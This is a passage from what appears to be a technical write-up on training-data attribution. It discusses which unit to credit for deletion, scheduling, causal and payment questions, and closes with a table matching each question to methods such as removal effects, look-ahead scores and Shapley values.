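These tests show that finding the right steps is weak evidence of having found the right data. Better performance after filtering is also weak evidence, since a filter can remove noisy or redundant samples without identifying what caused a particular behaviour. The tests used one small model, one planted word and methods based on gradient similarity, so they don't rule out that unrolling would find the right rollouts.

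### Matching the unit to the question

For questions about deletion, credit should go to the whole example, but the right comparison depends on the purpose. A developer choosing data for a future model should average an example's effect over the data orders that the next run could use. To find out how a document affected an existing model, the developer should compare the recorded run with the same run without any of the document's uses. If the concern is privacy, the outcome measured should be the model's loss on the document itself, because a model can memorise a document that has almost no effect on its average test loss.

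To schedule data for the next run, developers need to credit something that will exist in that run, such as a type of data within a stage. During a run, they can also choose among individual examples using Deng and colleagues' short look-ahead scores, which estimate an example's effect a few steps later.

Payment is the hardest case, because contributors have to share a fixed amount. Removal effects can add up to more than the total, as they do for A and B. Immediate credits add up correctly but would charge B for a contribution that improved the final model. The Shapley value over whole runs avoids both problems in this example, but it takes too much computation for large models, and someone still has to decide who counts as a player. Treating everything from one contributor as a single player would at least keep contributors from gaining by splitting a text into pieces, if they can't register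 twice.

| Question | Unit | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to delete | Whole example, or a group of examples | Whole-example removal effect, estimated with metagradients or SOURCE; retraining for large groups | Separate effects may not add up |
| When to schedule data | Type of data within a stage | Controlled runs that move the data; look-ahead scores for choices during training | The best time may depend on the learning-rate schedule |
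| What caused a change at a given step | Example-time pair | Immediate credit, with a formula that matches the optimizer | Later steps may undo or reverse the effect |
| Whom to pay | All the data from one contributor | Shapley value over whole runs, averaged over data orders; In-Run Data Shapley where that is impractical | The shares depend on who counts as a player |
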